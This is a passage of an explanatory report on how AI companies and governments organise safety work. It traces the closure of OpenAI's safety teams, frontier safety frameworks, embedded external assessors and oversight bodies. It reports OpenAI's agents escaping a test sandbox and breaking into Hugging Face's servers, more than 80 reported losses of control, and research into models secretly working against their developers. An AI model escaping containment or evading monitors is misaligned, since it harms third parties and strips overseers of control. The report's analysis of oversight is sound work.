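The safety score also rewards caution without limit. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at a cost of $4,000 each. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead caught about 19 points more cases than the single agent, so the lead may have made the team more cautious than the balance the researchers were trying to restore. All the models came from one company, two of the four authors work there, and one of its programmes supported the research.

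The safety lead also differs a lot from a separate safety department, because it was one of the coders, could see all the code, and could repair anything without asking. The arrangement closest to a distant office with formal authority had coders report their concerns to the manager, and it failed. The manager depended on coders that rarely looked for problems outside their own parts, which fits the earlier argument that authority is of little use without information.

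People might respond differently to all of these arrangements. The agents had no bonuses or careers, so the lead lost nothing by rewriting a colleague's code and the colleague had no reason to resent it. They were also copies of the same model, so the lead probably thought much like the coders it checked. The agents were trained to stay within their instructions, which probably made them more likely than a worried engineer to ignore problems outside their own parts. In the sepsis job, anyone who ran the program on the training data could see the harm within minutes, whereas a bank or a space agency may not discover what it has missed for years.

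Each run also started from scratch, so the slower effects of a safety office could not appear. A human safety lead works with the same people for years. Her colleagues may gradually leave all the checking to her, as Pernell and her co-authors think traders did with their chief risk officers, and she may learn which objections her managers don't want to hear.

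## What happened to OpenAI's dedicated safety teams?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a longer record than an experiment that starts afresh with every run, which can't show how years of arguing with colleagues affect a safety team. Since 2023 OpenAI has had at least four teams working on dangers from more powerful AI. It closed three of them between May 2024 and February 2026, and the *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree about whether it closed the fourth in July 2026. That same month OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reorganisations caused the attack.

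### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, which nobody knew how to do. It had about 20 members, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

By December 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work roughly by how far off each danger was. The Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of existing models and products, and the Superalignment team worked on future ones, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A third team, Preparedness, tested new models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

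OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over the next four years. AI researchers need computing power at least as much as money, because they can't train or test a large model without it. But the promise was for a fixed amount, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI added capacity. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, set aside 20 for the team, and tripled its total every year, those 20 units would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

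The team apparently never received even the promised share, according to unnamed sources cited by *Fortune* in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research.

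There is a good argument for doing that, since a method for controlling AI is useful only if the people who train the models adopt it. But the timing suggests that OpenAI was mostly reacting to the loss of both of the team's heads. Sutskever had also voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within a week, so the team had probably lost much of its support among OpenAI's leaders six months before it closed.

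Integrating the safety work didn't stop specialists from leaving. John Schulman, another founder, took over the alignment work and left for a rival, Anthropic, that August. Fortune (2024) listed seven other researchers who had gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. Rival companies were recruiting hard, so some would have left under any structure. Still, the departures left OpenAI with less expertise to spread through its research teams.

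### Two advisory teams

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its chief economist and spread the other members among existing teams.

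A month earlier, Altman had made Joshua Achiam head of a new Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to keep the whole company focused on its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team had six or seven members when OpenAI closed it in February 2026 and moved them elsewhere. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Achiam became chief futurist, but by August he had left OpenAI, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

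| Team | Task | Head | Lifespan | Known resources | OpenAI's reason for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Sutskever and Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 20 people and a promise of computing power | Closer integration with other research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how ready OpenAI and the world were | Brundage | Until October 2024 | Not public | Its head was leaving |
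| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company to its mission | Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Six or seven people | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic abilities and planning safeguards | First Aleksander Madry, most recently Dylan Scandinaro | Since October 2023, with its survival after July 2026 in dispute | A head's salary of $550,000, plus shares | OpenAI denies closing it |

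The theory predicted that a unit created mainly to satisfy outsiders would be easy to close. These closures fit that prediction, but they don't prove that OpenAI created any of the teams for that reason. A team of seven advisers created in earnest is also easy to close, because no product depends on it. Each of the three teams closed when its head left or changed jobs, which suggests that OpenAI saw each one largely as its head's project. A company that considered the task permanent would probably have appointed a successor, as OpenAI eventually did at Preparedness.

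### Safety moves under research

The largest change came in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke had led Safety Systems since 2024, and his work included training models to behave safely and testing them for dangerous abilities. On 10 July *Wired* reported that he was leaving and that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI gave her the new position of vice-president of research and safety and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

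The merger left the safety teams in place but changed who settles their disputes with researchers. The argument for it is strongest in training, because the people who train a model largely determine how it behaves, and a safety researcher who sees the model only at the end can do little except object. The drawback is that Glaese now has to weigh research progress against caution herself. A dispute that once went to someone above both groups might now end with her. By contrast, when NASA's safety chief objected to a shuttle launch in 2006, NASA's arrangement worked because the dispute reached the top of the agency.

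The merger may also affect computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that he leaves decisions about computing power for research to "Mark or Jakob", according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He presumably meant Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An executive who oversees both kinds of work can increase or cut safety researchers' share of chips without another department's agreement. The earlier promise of 20% at least gave outsiders a figure to ask about.

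In the same interview, Brockman said that OpenAI had a culture of confronting risks throughout the company, and that its founders had started it partly because of those risks. If he is right, it matters less which department the safety staff belong to. But the founders' motives in 2015 are weak evidence of how a much larger company makes decisions before a launch, and several people who worked on safety there have described the culture very differently.

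### Is there still a Preparedness team?

Preparedness had the most practical task of the four teams. Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it at first, but OpenAI later moved him to research on AI reasoning, and other researchers soon left the team, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. In February 2026 Altman hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team. Altman wrote that he would sleep better that night and that the two would work closely on changes "across our entire company".

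The team's work supported the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on which model abilities require which tests and safeguards. Other AI companies have similar policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, the team measured a model's abilities but had no power to stop anything. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's findings and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders made the decision, which the board could reverse.

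In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cyber security to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for three subjects (cyber security, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI), who all reported to Jain, its head of safety.

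Several news sites had repeated the original story. Engadget added OpenAI's denial and apologised for inaccurate information. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget says it understands that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as the team's leader. The Next Web also updated its story and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but it stood by part of its account. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

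Both sides accept that different senior people are responsible for different subjects. Neither has claimed that the work stopped, and Constantin writes that nobody seems to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether these people still form one team or belong to several others. Both accounts could be nearly true if the specialists work in different groups but answer to Jain on catastrophic risks. Scandinaro's removal as head is less certain than the division by subject, because it rests on what Engadget "understands" rather than on OpenAI's public statement.

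Who combines the specialists' findings matters more than the team's name. Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can sometimes break out of a test environment, and the self-improvement specialists find that it can run simple experiments without help. Neither finding might be alarming by itself, but a model that can do both could escape and then improve itself. Combining such findings would naturally be the job of a head of Preparedness. According to OpenAI, Jain now oversees all three leaders and is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work. This resembles the dispute over the White House pandemic office, where the expertise stayed but no senior official worked on the subject full-time.

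### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a test environment supposed to be cut off from the internet. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents running on those models got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI was responsible for containing and monitoring its agents, and it failed at both. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. It isn't publicly clear which OpenAI team ran the sandbox or was supposed to monitor the agents. Outsiders therefore can't say whether a different structure would have given the work to a more capable team, but the dates rule out some explanations.

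| Date in 2026 | Reorganisation | Attack and response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | *Wired* reports the merger of safety and research | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the *Financial Times* | |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies disbanding it | OpenAI announces new safeguards |

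The attack ended more than two weeks before the end of July, so any change to Preparedness at that point could not have caused it. The Israeli news site CTech stressed how soon the reported closure followed OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. If the report is right, that timing may reflect the company's priorities, but it is not evidence of what caused the attack.

The merger is also an unlikely cause, because *Wired* reported it only a day before the attack began, and OpenAI must have designed the sandbox and its monitoring before then. Managers had presumably been discussing the change for some time, so Heidecke's departure might have distracted people while they prepared the tests, or slowed their response, but no public evidence shows that it did.

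An indirect link is possible. Some of Superalignment's research was on how to supervise AI systems that people can't easily check, and two more years of that work might have produced better monitoring. But someone would also have had to persuade the engineers who ran the hacking tests to use it.

The attack is also evidence that the older structure was not enough, since OpenAI prepared the tests while it still had a separate safety organisation and a Preparedness team with a full-time head. But it is only weak evidence against dedicated teams, because Preparedness may have had no say in how the sandbox worked.

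Brockman said that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Kommersant reports that another OpenAI representative blamed unexpectedly fast progress in the models and a shortage of measures for detecting misaligned behaviour. If Brockman is right, the weak point was measuring dangerous abilities, which was Preparedness's speciality. The team may have measured badly, in which case better tests would fix the problem. Or it may have measured well without affecting how the engineers set up the tests, in which case more authority might fix it.

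The framework itself may not have worked either. In late July, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to meet the framework's definition of "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI had committed to having specific safeguards in place before continuing to develop a model at that level. If Calvin's reading as an outsider is correct, OpenAI did not apply its own rule for stopping development.

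### Changing the controls

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks and would make more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and tests. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says the work had become more urgent because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the critical level.

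By November, OpenAI had made substantial changes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access, on systems with several layers of isolation, while teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI now monitors these models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal use with tools. The company also concludes that it should not rely on a sandbox alone to contain highly capable models.

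Either a research department or a separate safety department could carry out these measures. But reporting lines matter, because somebody has to keep the measures going when they slow down a training run. Microsoft, for example, stopped replacing its old signing keys after the procedure caused an outage.

### Dismissals and a resignation

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which raised doubts about how freely safety staff could object. The company said that they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the board and its safety committee, among others, Financial Express reported.

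Korbak had been talking to outside safety evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on the danger that new designs would make it harder for people to monitor how a model reasons. According to the letter, he had support from board members and executives and kept his managers informed. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove.

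Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI says its investigation found more than the letter describes. Whoever is right, safety researchers without a veto depend on informal influence, which they get by talking to colleagues, directors and outside experts. If the dismissals made others afraid to have those conversations, as the letter claims, safety staff would lose real authority even if the formal structure stayed the same. OpenAI replied that it encourages such debate and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

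David Robinson resigned soon afterwards and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He was one of the leaders on the Safety Systems team, though some news reports mistakenly called him OpenAI's head of safety.

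Robinson argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He criticized its policy of "iterative deployment", or releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He blamed a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

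A reasonable defence of iterative deployment is that a company can learn from small problems with today's models how to prevent larger ones later. This works only if the early problems are small and the company is the first to find them. The Hugging Face attack, which arose during internal testing, was serious, and the victim found it first. But it was survivable, and OpenAI changed its controls afterwards, so both sides of the argument can cite it.

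Robinson's essay is useful evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because few people saw as many launches from the inside. It is less useful for deciding where to put safety work, because he belonged to a dedicated safety team and describes a company that moved too fast despite having one. OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

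### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has ruled on the allegations or the requested orders.

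The opening paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* make several allegations about responsibility:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
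- It broke its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- The attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability.

Bonta's theory in these paragraphs concerns culture and controls. He doesn't blame the July merger, the closure of any team or a shortage of safety staff. His second allegation makes the merger an even less likely cause, since it puts the first failures weeks before *Wired*'s report. Of the four allegations, it would also be the most useful to prove, because records of who received the warnings and what they did next would show whether the signs reached a safety team that lacked authority, an engineering team busy with other work, or nobody.

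Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, when the losses occurred, and how serious they were. Better monitoring may also have raised the total. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give him detailed information about the incidents.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. If companies with different structures had similar failures, OpenAI's reorganisations are less likely to explain the attack, although those failures don't show that OpenAI took enough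 care.

### Who can stop a model now?

Two days after California sued, OpenAI described how it decides whether a model can move from research to use by its own employees, and then to the public. Each step requires a safety review. The company says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. An optional review is weaker than a required one because the people who want to go ahead could be the ones who decide whether to ask for it.

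The board's committee may have more power than any of the teams had. Its formal duty is to OpenAI's mission, not to shareholders, and it supposedly has an effective right to halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure. It also sits above the executives who set launch dates, unlike Superalignment or Preparedness. But its directors depend on staff to tell them what a model can do, so they have the same problem as the invented bank's security chief, who could stop any change but had time to examine only a few.

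OpenAI has paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that OpenAI's safety function works, but the public record doesn't show who first asked for the delay, or whether OpenAI's leaders would have agreed to it without the Hugging Face attack.

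## How do other AI companies and governments place AI safety work?

OpenAI publishes an account of who may review a decision to release a model. Most of its rivals publish less, so outsiders have to infer their arrangements from policies, job titles and leaks. Anthropic gives one senior officer a say in major decisions, Google DeepMind relies on review councils, Microsoft places specialists across its divisions, and Meta moved most of its specialists into product work. Governments have set up testing bodies, but of those covered here, only the European Union's has legal power over the companies.

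### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, a Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant decisions to train or release a model and for making sure the policy gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive receive reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. They share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to the board.

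On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than OpenAI gave its Preparedness team. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Colleagues will find it hard to ignore someone of his rank, and he understands the models, but he also has his own research to advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the officer makes risk decisions or challenges other people's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, so an officer who wants to stop a model now has a weaker rule to cite.

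Several teams at Anthropic do safety research. One studies alignment, and Jan Leike joined it after he left OpenAI. Another studies what happens inside models, and a third builds safeguards against misuse. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 Anthropic kept this team in the policy department, separate from the researchers who trained the models. This probably made it easier for the testers to report bad news but harder for them to learn about problems early.

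In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This resembles Microsoft's 2002 pause in ordinary Windows development. Moving engineers out of product work keeps it from competing for their attention, at least for a while, and they already know the code. But the transfer covers only part of AI safety. An engineer who can close a hole in the company's network may not know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Much also depends on how long the engineers stay and whether Anthropic promotes them for the new work.

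### Review councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has both dedicated research teams and committees of senior staff. By 2024 it had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence, with one group working on alignment and another testing for dangerous abilities. The team was part of a larger safety organisation that also trained the current Gemini models to behave safely, so researchers studying future systems had close colleagues working on the existing product. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have lacked this link.

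*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes two councils that guided Google DeepMind's evaluation work. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed projects on ethical and safety grounds, and the AGI Safety Council concentrated on extreme risks. Both could also ask for new research. For example, reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the company's methods for measuring bias in them were poor, which led to new tests.

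Weidinger and colleagues also describe two kinds of testing. Developers can run "development evaluations" as often as they like while they improve a model. "Assurance evaluations" come before a decision about public release and use questions the developers have not seen, because developers who knew the questions could train the model to pass without making it safer. A company can therefore keep both kinds of test in-house and still get some independence.

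Senior people on a council have enough rank to settle disputes, but they have other jobs and see only what someone brings to them. Only Google employees wrote the 2024 account, and they describe the councils as "invaluable" without saying how often either one delayed a model.

### Microsoft's hub and Meta's dispersal

Microsoft uses a hub-and-spoke structure. Its Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. "Champions" in the product divisions help colleagues apply the rules and refer hard cases to the office. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 400 people in this network, over half of them working on responsible AI full-time. The rest do this work alongside other duties, so Microsoft combines dedicated specialists with integration into existing roles.

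The number of spokes is a poor measure of how much help product teams get. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which had helped designers turn the central office's principles into features. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven by late 2022. The central office and its principles remained, but Microsoft lost some of the staff who knew how to apply them. Microsoft replied that it had added people to the central office and the product teams.

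Product staff can also go around the hub. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The board could review only the releases it was told about, and a small trial may have seemed too minor to need approval.

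Meta went further towards integration. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, which it had set up in 2019 to look for problems such as bias in its systems. Most of the staff moved to the generative AI product group, and others to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said they would keep working on responsible AI across the company and that the move would bring them closer to the products. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its own reorganisations.

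Meta came to rely on product staff, senior managers and a written framework instead of a central team. The framework leaves decisions about the most dangerous models to a named group of leaders. For more ordinary risks, internal documents leaked in May 2025 described a plan for AI to make as many as 90% of the decisions in privacy and safety reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an answer almost at once. Meta said people would still judge new and complicated cases. The plan would save a lot of time, but it relies on product teams to describe their own products accurately when they want to launch them.

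### What does a score of 0% mean?

These descriptions come from scattered sources, so they're hard to compare. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against the same 65 criteria, taken mostly from older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete account, and 100% for an exemplary one. Statements worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The table shows the results most relevant to where the work belongs.

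| Company | Risk executive | Central risk function | Ability to challenge managers | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 50% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 20% |

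The median score for a risk executive was 0% because eight of the 12 companies scored 0%. It would have been 0% even if the other four had scored 100%.

More importantly, the scores cover only what a company promises in its framework. Stelling and colleagues write that no company "has established a central risk function", but their method can show only that no framework clearly describes one. Microsoft scored 0% for a central risk function even though its Office of Responsible AI was writing rules for the whole company. Google DeepMind had two councils but scored 12% for governance because its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

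The opposite error is possible too. In its framework, xAI promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI ranked G42, an Emirati company, second on governance after helping to write its framework. SaferAI was therefore partly rating its own work, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

If a company's framework never mentions a team, the company can dissolve that team without breaking a promise, and outsiders may not notice. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the framework's promises some force but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

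The frameworks were better at describing how companies decide, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. They were much vaguer about who would argue against going ahead. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but only 50% for how decisions are challenged, because its leaders can decide without the group. Companies could fill many of the gaps by copying each other, since a framework that combined the best provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

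All 12 frameworks scored 0% on one other criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Outside assessors try to provide the independence that an internal team lacks. Companies have hired them for years, usually to test a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them, and to protect against blind spots. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the model remotely and read its raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.

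An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its records and staff as well as its models. The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for embedded assessors because the failure involved monitoring and test environments that an outsider querying a model can't see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack at OpenAI but had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to follow.

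In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
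- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment late in training. The two plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
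- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The terms limit what the assessors can see and publish. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI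 uses only internally.

Critics objected most to OpenAI's control over conversations with its employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

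An approved list of employees can leave out everyone who knows about a serious problem, even if the company draws it up innocently. Suppose that five of 100 employees know about the problem and the company approves 20 at random. The chance that none of the five is on the list is about 32%. A company that picks the people it considers most relevant might lower that chance, but one that wants to hide the problem could raise it to 100%.

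The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also criticised the agreements. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his criticism on access. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, says that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors.

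OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to work more closely with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask the company for statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

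The agreements seem useful as four research projects. Apollo's questions are important, and few outsiders have been able to examine a company's largest training run. But the agreements don't amount to treating assessors like employees, who can ask a colleague what went wrong last week.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

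Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
3. They have employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

Only METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it uses evaluators because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

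Six people may still be too few. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who have decades of established procedure to follow. Bank examiners also work for a government, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and an assessor that embarrasses one company may worry that others will refuse it access.

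In an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, METR had high access to Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could also disclose this removal and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

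Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help competitors go faster and increase the danger. This argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. The redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

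The best evidence that METR judged independently is that it partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If an internal team had reached the same conclusion, people outside the company might not have heard about it.

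Neither company's assessors can stop a model. They can only publish their findings, so any power they have depends on how directors, customers and governments react. By contrast, NASA's safety staff before 2003 had to sign off before a launch but could do little analysis of their own.

### Government bodies

Several governments now have their own AI specialists, with very different powers.

| Body | Parent | Staff | Powers |
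|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models that companies share voluntarily; cannot block a release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | Small; Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Voluntary testing and standards |
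| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can restrict models and impose fines |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Unclear; the director of national intelligence leads it | Unclear | None from the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies |

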